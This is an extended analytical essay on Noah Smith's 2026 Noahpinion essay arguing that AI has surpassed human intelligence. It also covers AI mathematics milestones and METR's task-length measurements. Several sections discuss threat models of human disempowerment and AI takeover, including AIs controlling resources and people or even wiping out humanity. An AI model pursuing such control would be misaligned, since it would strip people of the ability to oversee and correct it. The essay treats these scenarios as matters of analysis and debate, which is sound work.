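# Noah Smith's argument that humans are no longer the smartest beings on Earth

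## The essay and its argument

*You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* is an essay that the American economist Noah Smith published in his newsletter, Noahpinion, on 13 February 2026. Smith argues that artificial intelligence has overtaken human beings in intelligence, or will within a couple of years, and that humanity's destiny is therefore mostly outside its control.

Smith was a professor before he turned to commentary, and he does not work in AI. Two months before the essay, he wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025) that what a godlike AI would do seemed unknowable. He compared asking the question to ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills. He added that he was not very afraid of such an AI destroying humanity.

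The February essay is much darker, and readers wrote in to ask what had changed his mind. Smith replied a few days later in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. The simple answer, he wrote, was that his rabbit had been ill and he was grumpy. He had grown up on science fiction about posthuman beings and had always expected something to supersede humanity eventually, so only his gloom about it was new. He had also come to worry more about AI killing people outright, which is a separate matter. The essay's mood is therefore weak evidence for or against its argument, which has to be judged on its premises.

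### February 2026

The essay came out at the end of two nervous weeks for the software industry. On 5 February, OpenAI announced that early versions of its new programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had helped to find faults in the model's training. The futurist John M. Smart, in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 3*, took this as the moment when machines began to improve themselves. That reads a lot into the announcement, since engineers who use a program to debug its next version are still running the project. But Noah Smith too expected that people might not stay involved for much longer.

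Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, a company that sells an AI writing tool, then published "Something Big Is Happening", a post of about 5,000 words. It had more than 75 million views on Twitter by 12 February, according to *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), whose author needed a dozen attempts to finish it and doubted that many of the 75 million had done so. Fortune published a shortened version as *Something big is happening in AI* (2026).

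Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and everyone else thought they were overreacting. His evidence came mostly from his own work. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours, and come back to a finished product he judged better than one he would have made himself. A couple of months earlier, he had still been guiding and correcting the AI. He warned that what had happened to programmers would happen next to lawyers, accountants, analysts and doctors, which the people building the systems estimated would take one to five years. He also reported that investors had just wiped $1 trillion off the value of software companies in a single week.

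This testimony comes from a man who sells AI products, and it concerns the kind of task AI was then best at. Nine days later, Fortune ran a reply under nearly the same headline, *Something big is happening in AI*. In it, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed with him that AI can complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but called his tone and his other conclusions irresponsible. Smith called the article "hand-wavey" and its author "a bit of a huckster", but recommended it anyway because he thought that, if anything, it understated how fast and how far things were changing.

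Shumer wrote about jobs, and most of his article is advice to pay for the better models, practise for an hour a day and save some money. Smith considered jobs the smaller part of the story. He wrote that, for the first time in recorded history, humans either are no longer the most intelligent beings on the planet or soon won't be, and that even many people inside the technology industry had not taken that in.

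### The terms

The systems Smith and Shumer had in mind are built around language models, programs that take a stretch of text and give every word in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", where "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. The model's guesses are bad at first. During training, a second program compares each guess with the word that came next, works out which of the model's internal numbers contributed to the error, and adjusts them slightly to make the right word more probable. Repeating this over a vast amount of text produces a model that can write fluently.

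A model needs more than fluency to finish a piece of software, so companies train it further on problems whose answers a program can check, and let it do more calculation on each question before it replies. In a footnote to *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith described these two techniques as probably the most important advance behind the new coding tools. Code suits this kind of training well because anyone can run it and see whether it works.

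An agent is a program that keeps applying an AI model, with access to tools, until a task is finished. In Shumer's account, the agent writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through its buttons, finds something that doesn't work, changes the code, and reports to its user only after the app passes the agent's own tests. Making software this way, by describing it in ordinary language and letting the AI write the code, is called vibe coding.

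Compute is the amount of calculation available for training and running AI models. It depends on chips, data centres and electricity, and Smith's forecast relies on the fact that money can buy these.

In its loosest sense, superintelligence means AI that exceeds human intelligence, though writers disagree on whether it must do so at every task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the word in a stronger sense, for an AI too smart for people to contain or control. *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* traces the habit of treating such an AI as inevitable to technology subcultures of the early 2000s, and compares it to biologists debating dinosaur enclosures without a realistic way to bring dinosaurs back. Smith's first claim needs only the weaker sense, an AI ahead of people "in any meaningful functional sense". If he had started from Yudkowsky's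 sense, he would have had nothing left to argue, because that definition already assumes people cannot control the AI.

Disempowerment, finally, is the loss of humanity's collective ability to decide its own future. Disempowered people can still be alive, and even comfortable. The paper *Gradual Disempowerment* helped popularise the term. Raymond Douglas, one of its co-authors, is quoted in *The Slow Way* as saying that if AI becomes capable enough, "there won't be anything that only humans can do", and much that people take for granted about what makes civilisation work would no longer hold.

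### The argument in six steps

Smith writes in a conversational style and numbers nothing, but his argument comes apart into these steps:

1. Intelligence is a matter of what a thing can do. How it does it is beside the point.
2. AI already does intellectual things that most people cannot do.
3. Humans still do some mental work better, but that will "probably not last", because compute and research effort are growing so fast.
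4. So humans are "arguably" second in intelligence already, and if not, they will be at some point in the next couple of years.
5. A weaker party that lives beside a stronger one does not control its own future.
6. So humanity's destiny is "(mostly)" out of its hands.

In the first step of his argument, Smith compares AI to vehicles. A submarine can outrun any fish without paddling fins, and an aeroplane can fly higher than any bird without flapping its wings. On this view, AI can be smarter than humans even if it doesn't really think. The comparison answers that objection fairly well, but speed and altitude can each be measured in a single unit, and intelligence can't. Smith himself concedes a few lines earlier that there is "no single unarguable measure" of intelligence, as there is for distance or time. The comparison therefore shows that a machine can outperform humans by a different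 method, but not how to decide which is smarter when the machine is far ahead at some things and behind at others.

The second step rests on three examples: gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for secondary-school students), difficult open problems in mathematics that AI solved by itself, and top marks in graduate courses. Smith says that most humans can't do any of these things, which is true, but this compares AI with ordinary individuals. The essay's title is about a type of being, and Smith says humankind has held first place until now. Humankind includes the people who set the Olympiad problems, as well as universities and libraries, which contain more knowledge than any one person holds. An AI could outperform nearly every individual and still be less capable than people working together.

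The third step is a forecast, and some of its support is firmer than the rest. The firmest evidence is that planned spending on AI for 2026 and the years after far exceeded anything before it. Smith adds that ability rises with compute, and that AI will itself look for better ways to use compute. He also cites the METR curve, which charts how long a task AI can manage, as evidence that AI was quickly getting better at sustained work, until recently one of its main weaknesses. The forecast is less firm about the abilities AI still lacked. AI had no long-term memory and could not learn on the fly, and Smith writes that both problems "will eventually be solved". That is less definite than "in the next couple of years", which matters a good deal if step four can't happen until they are solved.

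Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) examines an older version of this reasoning premise by premise, from a sceptic's point of view. Two of the premises are that minds much cleverer than ours are possible, and that computers still have plenty of room to get smaller and faster. On the first, the talk acknowledges how little anyone knew. The cleverest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person, or sixty thousand times as smart. Ten years later, Smith could skip most of this because machines were already doing difficult mathematics. His first claim requires only a small lead over humans, so it holds even if the limit on intelligence turns out to be low. A low limit would weaken his second claim, because machines only slightly cleverer than humans would have less obvious means of taking over.

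Smith states his first claim without a hedge in the title ("you are no longer") but qualifies it in the body. There he uses "arguably" and refers to the next couple of years, and he sums up the claim by writing that humans "no longer are — or soon no longer will be" on top. He hedges the second claim only with the bracketed "mostly" in the subtitle, where he does not say what the remainder might consist of or who would get to use it.

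Step five gets the least support in the freely readable text. What it gets is an animal story.

### The rabbit and the tiger

The day before Smith wrote the essay, his pet rabbit accidentally bit him while trying to move a towel with its teeth. He treated the cut with ointment and a plaster, but the same accident with a pet tiger would have killed him. He reasons that people mostly keep pets that are smaller and weaker than they are because they can train such animals and, if necessary, hold them down. People never had to apply this rule to intelligence, because nothing was more intelligent than they were. Smith argues that something now is, and that for the rest of our lives "we'll all be sleeping next to a tiger."

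The best thing about the image is that the injury is an accident. The rabbit meant no harm, and a tiger reaching for the towel would have meant none either. The animal's strength determines whether the injury is minor or fatal, so a reader who accepts the story cannot be reassured by hearing that AI has no malice.

One of the argument's assumptions is that intelligence gives power over others in the way muscle does. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who works on existential risk, makes this case in a passage that Thought Economics reproduces. He says humanity owes its position on Earth to its brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. Tigers, for example, are much stronger than people, but people keep them in zoos. Bostrom adds that brains gave humans this position by making possible complex social organisation and a long accumulation of technical and economic advances. A clever human alone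 in a forest with a tiger would still be in danger. If intelligence leads to dominance in this way, a cleverer AI would also need organisation and accumulated resources. At present it would have to get them from us, which might be no obstacle, given how eagerly companies are handing them over.

The image also implies that AI is as independent as a tiger. A tiger gets hungry and moves about without instructions, while an AI agent in early 2026 started work when somebody gave it a task. Smith expects this gap to close as AI acts alone for longer periods and robotics gives it more control over the physical world, but this prediction repeats step three, and its timing is just as uncertain.

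The essay compares AI to a single tiger in the bedroom. In his follow-up, Smith says he expects AI to be "very fragmented", because no company has held a monopoly even briefly, and that if one AI went wrong, people could probably call in another to deal with it. Whether several AIs would be safer than one depends on whether they could come to terms with each other, a possibility Smith also raises.

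The tiger image illustrates a different danger from the one the essay is about. A tiger kills people, but Smith concludes that humanity will survive and no longer make the decisions, like the rabbit. He made the same point in a podcast interview with the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction* (2026), saying that if AI slips out of human ownership, people become "the pet of an alien superintelligence" of their own making.

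### Behind the paywall

The free part of the essay ends with the tiger, and the rest is for subscribers. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith writes that the post was about how humanity is "inevitably going to be disempowered" by the existence of AI, and that it ended on a note of hope.

Huxiu's Chinese-language article *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), roughly "Welcoming a future of deep disempowerment", appeared on 11 September and retells the essay at length. It needs careful reading because its author combines Smith's ideas with those of the economist Tyler Cowen and several others, and sometimes embellishes Smith's claims. Smith wrote that AI had solved difficult outstanding problems in mathematics. The retelling calls these "millennium-level" problems, a phrase that suggests the million-dollar Millennium Prize questions and does not appear in the free part of Smith's essay.

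Some passages carry Smith's name and are consistent with his summary. In them, he compares humanity's prospects with those of Native Americans after Europeans arrived. The essay's epigraph, from an 1876 speech by the Native American leader Charlo, introduces this comparison. Smith predicts that a worldwide network of increasingly autonomous AI agents will eventually decide where most of the planet's resources go, and may control people directly or indirectly. He also warns that humans may not always own everything.

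According to the Huxiu text, humans will be disempowered within decades if exponential progress continues and later if it hits bottlenecks, but it will happen eventually because people now know that piling up compute produces superhuman intelligence. The summary attached to the same article gives ten years instead. The longer period is more consistent with what Smith wrote elsewhere that month, so the couple of years in the free text should be read as a date for the first claim only. Smith seems to allow for a generation or more between humans being outclassed and being disempowered.

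Smith ended the essay with some hope, suggesting that superintelligent AI might rescue humanity from troubles of its own making: low birth rates, "fascist overlords", and the end of scientific discovery driven by humans. He likened the result to the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, where AIs run things and look after humans who no longer have much to do. He found this future wistful and in some ways sad, though "not particularly terrifying".

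Smith explained his reasons on the podcast with Benzell and Fradkin. He said that industrial life had already pushed fertility below the level that keeps a population steady, and he thought social media was pushing it towards extinction. New ideas were also getting harder to find, a result he credited to the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The cleverest people were already doing research, so the extra researchers were more ordinary ones "trying chemicals in a vat". Farming societies had faced similar limits when they kept outgrowing their land and forests, and humanity had escaped through steam power and science. Smith saw AI as another such gamble, and he was glad that people had made it even though it might kill them.

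Smith called a Culture-like outcome the most likely one. He could also imagine the AIs wiping people out and later recreating the species from its genes, which would produce a Culture populated by replacements. His optimism is compatible with the second claim because in each of these futures the AIs decide what happens to people, as a keeper does for a rabbit, even if they rescue science and the birth rate.

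### Two claims, and the step between them

The claim about intelligence and the claim about destiny need different evidence. Test results and finished work are relevant to the first. The second depends on who owns the machines and the power stations, who can switch an AI off, and whether an AI pursues goals of its own without being asked.

So the first claim could be true even if the second is false. People often direct others who are cleverer than they are. Cabinets employ physicists, and company owners hire engineers whose work they could not do. Smith's own economic views are also consistent with this. On the podcast he said AI was certain to transform the economy, since he thought it was already doing so. But he thought growth of 20% was unlikely in any of the next twenty years, because land use, regulation and the slow pace of building physical things would hold it back. A few days after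 the essay he wrote that AI would need humans as its agents in the physical world for years to come.

Judging by what he wrote that month, I think he would answer that these are only delays. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* he argues that economic pressure will push people out of every process that can run without them, because keeping them costs money. The physicist in the ministry is one of a few thousand, shares most of the minister's interests, and retires at sixty-five. AI can run in as many copies as there are chips for, and each firm or government that gives it more freedom to act gains an advantage over those that hesitate. On this account, people give up control piece by piece for good commercial reasons, without anyone having to seize it.

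That is a serious argument, but it is at least as much about competition among people as about intelligence, and people can sometimes change the terms on which they compete. Smith himself seems to leave the outcome open. Although he wrote "inevitably" to his readers, he told Benzell and Fradkin that if human society keeps control over what AI produces, he is confident it will find ways to share the proceeds so that everyone lives well. That condition makes sense only if the outcome is still partly under human control.

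The second claim could also come true without the first. Shumer, who has spent six years building an AI company, wrote that he had almost no influence over what was coming, and that a few hundred researchers at a handful of firms were shaping it. For nearly everyone else on Earth, that means other humans already control the future.

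## Mathematics: contest medals and open problems

Smith begins his case that AI has caught up with people by citing its Olympiad medals, the difficult open problems he said it had solved "all on its own" and its marks in graduate courses. He gave no scores and did not name the problems or courses, so it takes some research to find out how much of this was true when he wrote it.

### What AI could do in February 2026

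The Olympiad sets six problems over two days, each worth seven points, and requires full written proofs. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the mark needed for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's at the company's request. Both models wrote in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit. Neither solved the sixth problem, which a handful of human contestants did. Smith's statement about gold medals was therefore accurate, though the best human contestants still outscored the models.

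AI's results on open problems need more careful interpretation than its contest medals. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, which became the usual testing ground for AI. Experts had failed for decades to solve some of them, but almost no one had tried others. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten, but it had found the answers in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution.

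A more convincing case came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 and a proof-writing program called Aristotle solved problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that they had done it more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. So AI could solve open problems with very little help a month before Smith's essay, but they were minor ones. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a language model first settled even a "somewhat famous" problem on 20 May, so Smith was about three months early in calling the problems AI could solve "difficult".

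The graduate marks are the weakest of his examples, because courses mostly test what textbooks already explain, and the models trained on textbooks. Still, people who did mathematics noticed a rapid change. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) gives a chronology in which language models are toys in 2024, interesting toys in summer 2025, and "holy god" in early 2026.

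### The ten months after the essay

The Olympiad stopped being a useful comparison between humans and AI in 2026. Systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, earned full marks that year, Agence France-Presse reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

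AI models also improved quickly on FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its research-level problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer be used to distinguish between strong models.

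AI was also solving more famous open problems. Soon after the essay, GPT-5.4 Pro proved a 1966 conjecture by Erdős and two colleagues about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had worked on the question for years, was struck by the proof's method, which skipped the translation into probability that specialists had used since a 1935 paper by Erdős. In May an OpenAI model disproved what Fortune (2026) describes as an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in combinatorial geometry. By August OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Cambridge mathematician Gowers (2026) writes that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.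 A month later it released hundreds of results at once (706 by Williams's count).

Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis tightly limits how far that estimate can be from the true count. Before the announcement, Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay problems by the end of the year.

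Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Volunteers spent the next day on it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describe four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to a shared library and was not Alpöge's own wording.
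- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the library's statement.
- Several independently written proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with proofs of their own soundness.

These results needed different amounts of human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge led the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Riemann result is the most impressive of the year, but the October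 results are better evidence for Smith's "all on its own" claim.

### A disproof you can check by hand

Most of these results are far too long for a lay reader to follow. The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture by Alpöge and Claude in July is an exception, because the counterexample fits into 216 characters. Ott-Heinrich Keller formulated the conjecture in 1939, and Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of 18 problems for the coming century. Alpöge used the model Claude Fable and announced the result on X, where he thanked a colleague for suggesting the question.

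The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some maps are reversible, meaning anyone who knows the output can work out the input. Doubling a number is reversible, but squaring is not, because 2 and −2 both give 4.

For a map of three numbers, the Jacobian determinant gives the factor by which the volume of a tiny box around a point grows or shrinks, with a minus sign if the map also turns the box into its mirror image. A determinant of zero means that the map flattens the box at that scale. Keller's conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has an inverse that is also a polynomial map. This is easy to see for a map of one number, since a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line.

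To refute the conjecture, it is enough to produce one polynomial map whose determinant is constant and not zero, and which sends two different inputs to the same output. Alpöge's map takes three numbers x, y and z and returns these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Try x = 0, y = 0, z = −1/4. Almost every term vanishes, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0).

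Now try x = 1, y = −3/2, z = 13/2. Here xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both come to −1/2. The first output is −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4. The second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8, which is 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, also 0. The result is (−1/4, 0, 0) again. Two different inputs have the same output, so nobody who has only the output can tell which one it came from. (A third input, −1, 3/2 and 13/2, ends up there too.)

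To calculate the determinant, one uses calculus to find how fast each of the three outputs changes with each of the three inputs, then arranges the nine expressions in a square and combines them by a standard formula. Every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed this with a second proof-checking program, Isabelle, within a day or so of the announcement. They also extended the counterexample to every number of variables above three. The two-variable version of the conjecture is a separate question that this map does not resolve.

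Checking the calculation doesn't require trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude, but the calculation gives hardly any idea of why such a map exists or how anyone would think of it. Smith wrote on Noahpinion that summer that Tao himself had turned to AI for help understanding the solution.

### Why checkable answers help

A question like Keller's is hard to answer but easy to mark, which makes it close to ideal for training AI. A company can have a model attempt a problem many times, use a program to mark each attempt, and adjust the model to make the kind of reasoning behind the successful attempts more likely. No person has to read anything, so the process can run as fast as the available compute allows. Automatic marking also removes the real danger that a confident tone will sway a human marker.

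The same property helps after training, when a model can propose a thousand maps and a program can discard the ones that fail. Lean extends this checking from calculations to whole arguments, because it can reject a proof at the line where the logic breaks.

A lot of intellectual work can't be checked this way. No program can determine whether a company chose the right strategy or a judge gave the fairer sentence, and the evidence may take years to arrive and still be unclear. In the same post, Smith quotes Clifford Sosin, who calls coding, mathematics and most administrative work "tractably verifiable" and says that "most of what matters" is not.

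This weakens the inference from mathematical ability to general intelligence. Among people, an Olympiad medal is a fair sign of general ability, since a teenager who wins one can probably also learn a language or follow a contract. AI companies trained their models hardest on tasks where answers were easiest to check, so a model's medal is weaker evidence of its other abilities. Williams allows that AI might solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Smith answered in the summer that AI's abilities are "spiky" in different places from ours but are rising everywhere, and that the remaining human advantages tend to disappear about as fast as people identify them. That may be right, but more theorems won't settle it, because it is a claim about other kinds of work.

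### Gaps within mathematics

AI's abilities were uneven even within mathematics. In August, Gowers argued that language models could not yet be better than all humans at every part of the subject because, if they were, their speed would already have led to a very large number of new results. He expected his remarks to become outdated quickly, and OpenAI's October release looks a lot like the kind of output he had in mind.

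Other gaps lasted longer. At the end of October, dynomight estimated that AI made him about 50% more productive, even though it could often do in minutes what would have taken him hours. Doing mathematics also means thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganising the material until it is clear, and AI was still pretty bad at some of this. The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences went further in a statement quoted by Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*. It listed "providing key ideas" among the things for which human expertise will remain essential, but three weeks later Alpöge credited Claude with providing a key idea.

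The most careful argument for a limit comes from the search for elliptic curves of high rank, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described on 19 November. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is, roughly, the number of separate starting points needed to generate all the solutions that are fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Noam Elkies of Harvard found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024.

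In August 2026 Alpöge and the systems engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. According to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, they used an internal version of Claude and a fairly simple prompt, though both know the field well. Since then, people using AI have gone through about ten billion billion curves and found three of rank at least 32. All the new records depend on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and one of the searchers, Blair Butler, thinks finding out would take "some kind of genuine new idea".

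So AI was very good at exploiting a human idea but had not supplied the next one. This is weak evidence of a human advantage, because no human had supplied it either, and Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes saw no hint that any person or machine had such a method. The day after Quanta's article, Alpöge released the Riemann proof. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize that problem partly because they are pretty sure that solving it requires a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If he was right, the proof's 17 million lines contain such an idea.

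### Is it enough to be right?

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies were using their subject. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces the text. The signatories accept that AI can solve major outstanding problems in many fields, and so concede most of what Smith wanted to show with mathematics. They object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to mark progress because whoever solved it had almost certainly learned something that others could then simplify, teach and use. The signatories fear that if machines produce true statements faster than anyone can absorb them, people will lose the understanding that the problems were there to encourage.

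In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers writes that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand, and he doesn't want to call either temperament wrong. He also says that his research group had been trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how humans do it, but language models then learned to prove theorems without any of the group's insights. This is a good example of Smith's submarine analogy, in which a submarine outruns fish without paddling fins.

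Smith can therefore reply that the declaration misses his point. He claimed that AI would be ahead in a "functional" sense, and a proof establishes its theorem whether or not the prover understands it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind makes a similar argument in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He writes that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully understood, and that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury".

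The reply works for any task that ends with the proof. But explaining a result and seeing which other problems the same idea could solve are also tasks, and an AI that did them badly would be behind in a functional sense. Alpöge tried to produce a version of the Riemann proof that people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Some of that length may be due to the mathematics itself, since the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. For now, it is again up to mathematicians to find out why the Riemann hypothesis is true, presumably with help from AI.

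## The METR curve of task length

As evidence that AI was getting better at long tasks as well as hard ones such as proofs, Smith cited a chart from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Each point on the chart is one model, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its time horizon on the vertical axis. The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

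The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. People often misread it as the number of hours an AI can work without help, an interpretation METR rejects in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the chart. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

### How METR makes a point on the chart

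Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began with 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, each with a result that a program could score. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

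Next, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and timed them. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI. The study used more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR combines the successful times for each task with a geometric mean, which limits the effect of any one very slow attempt. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable human timings for them.

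Then the AI has its turn. METR runs each model as an agent on every task, about eight times in the original study, and counts how often it passes. Success gets rarer as the human time gets longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the decline:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, p is the AI's chance of success, and e is the constant 2.718... Because the formula uses logarithms, every doubling of task length counts equally, whether from one hour to two or from ten to twenty. A computer searches for the values of h and β that best match the AI's record of passes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon plotted on the chart. β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

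### The price of reliability

Take a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope β of 0.6 per doubling. The formula gives these chances:

| Time a person needs | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

In the first row, an 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than 10 hours. Since 2 to the power 2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about one fifth of the 50% horizon.

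An employer who reads "10 hours" and assigns ten-hour jobs should therefore expect half of them to fail. Even among two-hour jobs, one in five fails, and someone has to find out which. Checking may be quick for a program that either runs or crashes, but a subtle analysis can take nearly as long to check as to do.

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, and the gap can be larger. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the end of 2025, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. But the two horizons have been growing at about the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that, on the original trend, AI would be able to do a task 80% of the time about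 14 months after it could do it half the time. So the reliability gap delays a given use of AI by a couple of doublings, which matters to a business but does little to weaken Smith's argument.

Some work needs a success rate well above 80%. With the same slope, the formula would give the ten-hour model a 99% horizon of about three minutes, but this figure is calculated, not measured. One of the original study's main authors explains in a January note for METR (2026) that measuring it would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. METR had about 230 tasks in total.

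The 50% success rate also depends less on chance than it sounds. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AIs. In 83% of cases, an AI's repeated attempts at a task all ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if attempts were independent. Trying again therefore often won't help. A user who learned which tasks a model could do would get far more reliable work from it than the 50% figure suggests, but learning this takes experience with each new model.

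### From two seconds to a working week

The original study covered models from 2019 to 2025. GPT-2, the oldest, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), more than tripling each year. METR noted in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that the pace may have quickened to a doubling every four months in 2024.

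When Smith published on 13 February 2026, the highest point on the chart was probably GPT-5.2, at about six and a half hours (394 minutes, according to *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog). Claude Opus 4.6 was already out, but METR didn't add it until a week later. METR's first estimate for it was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours.

That interval is wide because METR was running out of tasks the model could fail. The fit needs plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% point to place it, and none of METR's took people longer than 30 hours. The blog nevertheless compared the two models' central estimates, even though the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval was below GPT-5.2's estimate. From that comparison it calculated a doubling time of 49 days, inferred that Anthropic had made a specific breakthrough, and projected a horizon of 60 hours by July. Errors tend to push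 all models the same way, so comparisons between models are a little more reliable than the intervals suggest, but not nearly enough to support those conclusions.

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake that had inflated the figure. Its software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat, and for strong models a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. The corrected estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the new interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

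A March note from METR (2026) shows how sensitive these estimates had become. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks under 15 minutes. If it had passed them all, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and so raise the estimate. Leaving out the tasks whose contents were public reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the difference came from a handful of optimisation problems at which Opus 4.6 excelled.

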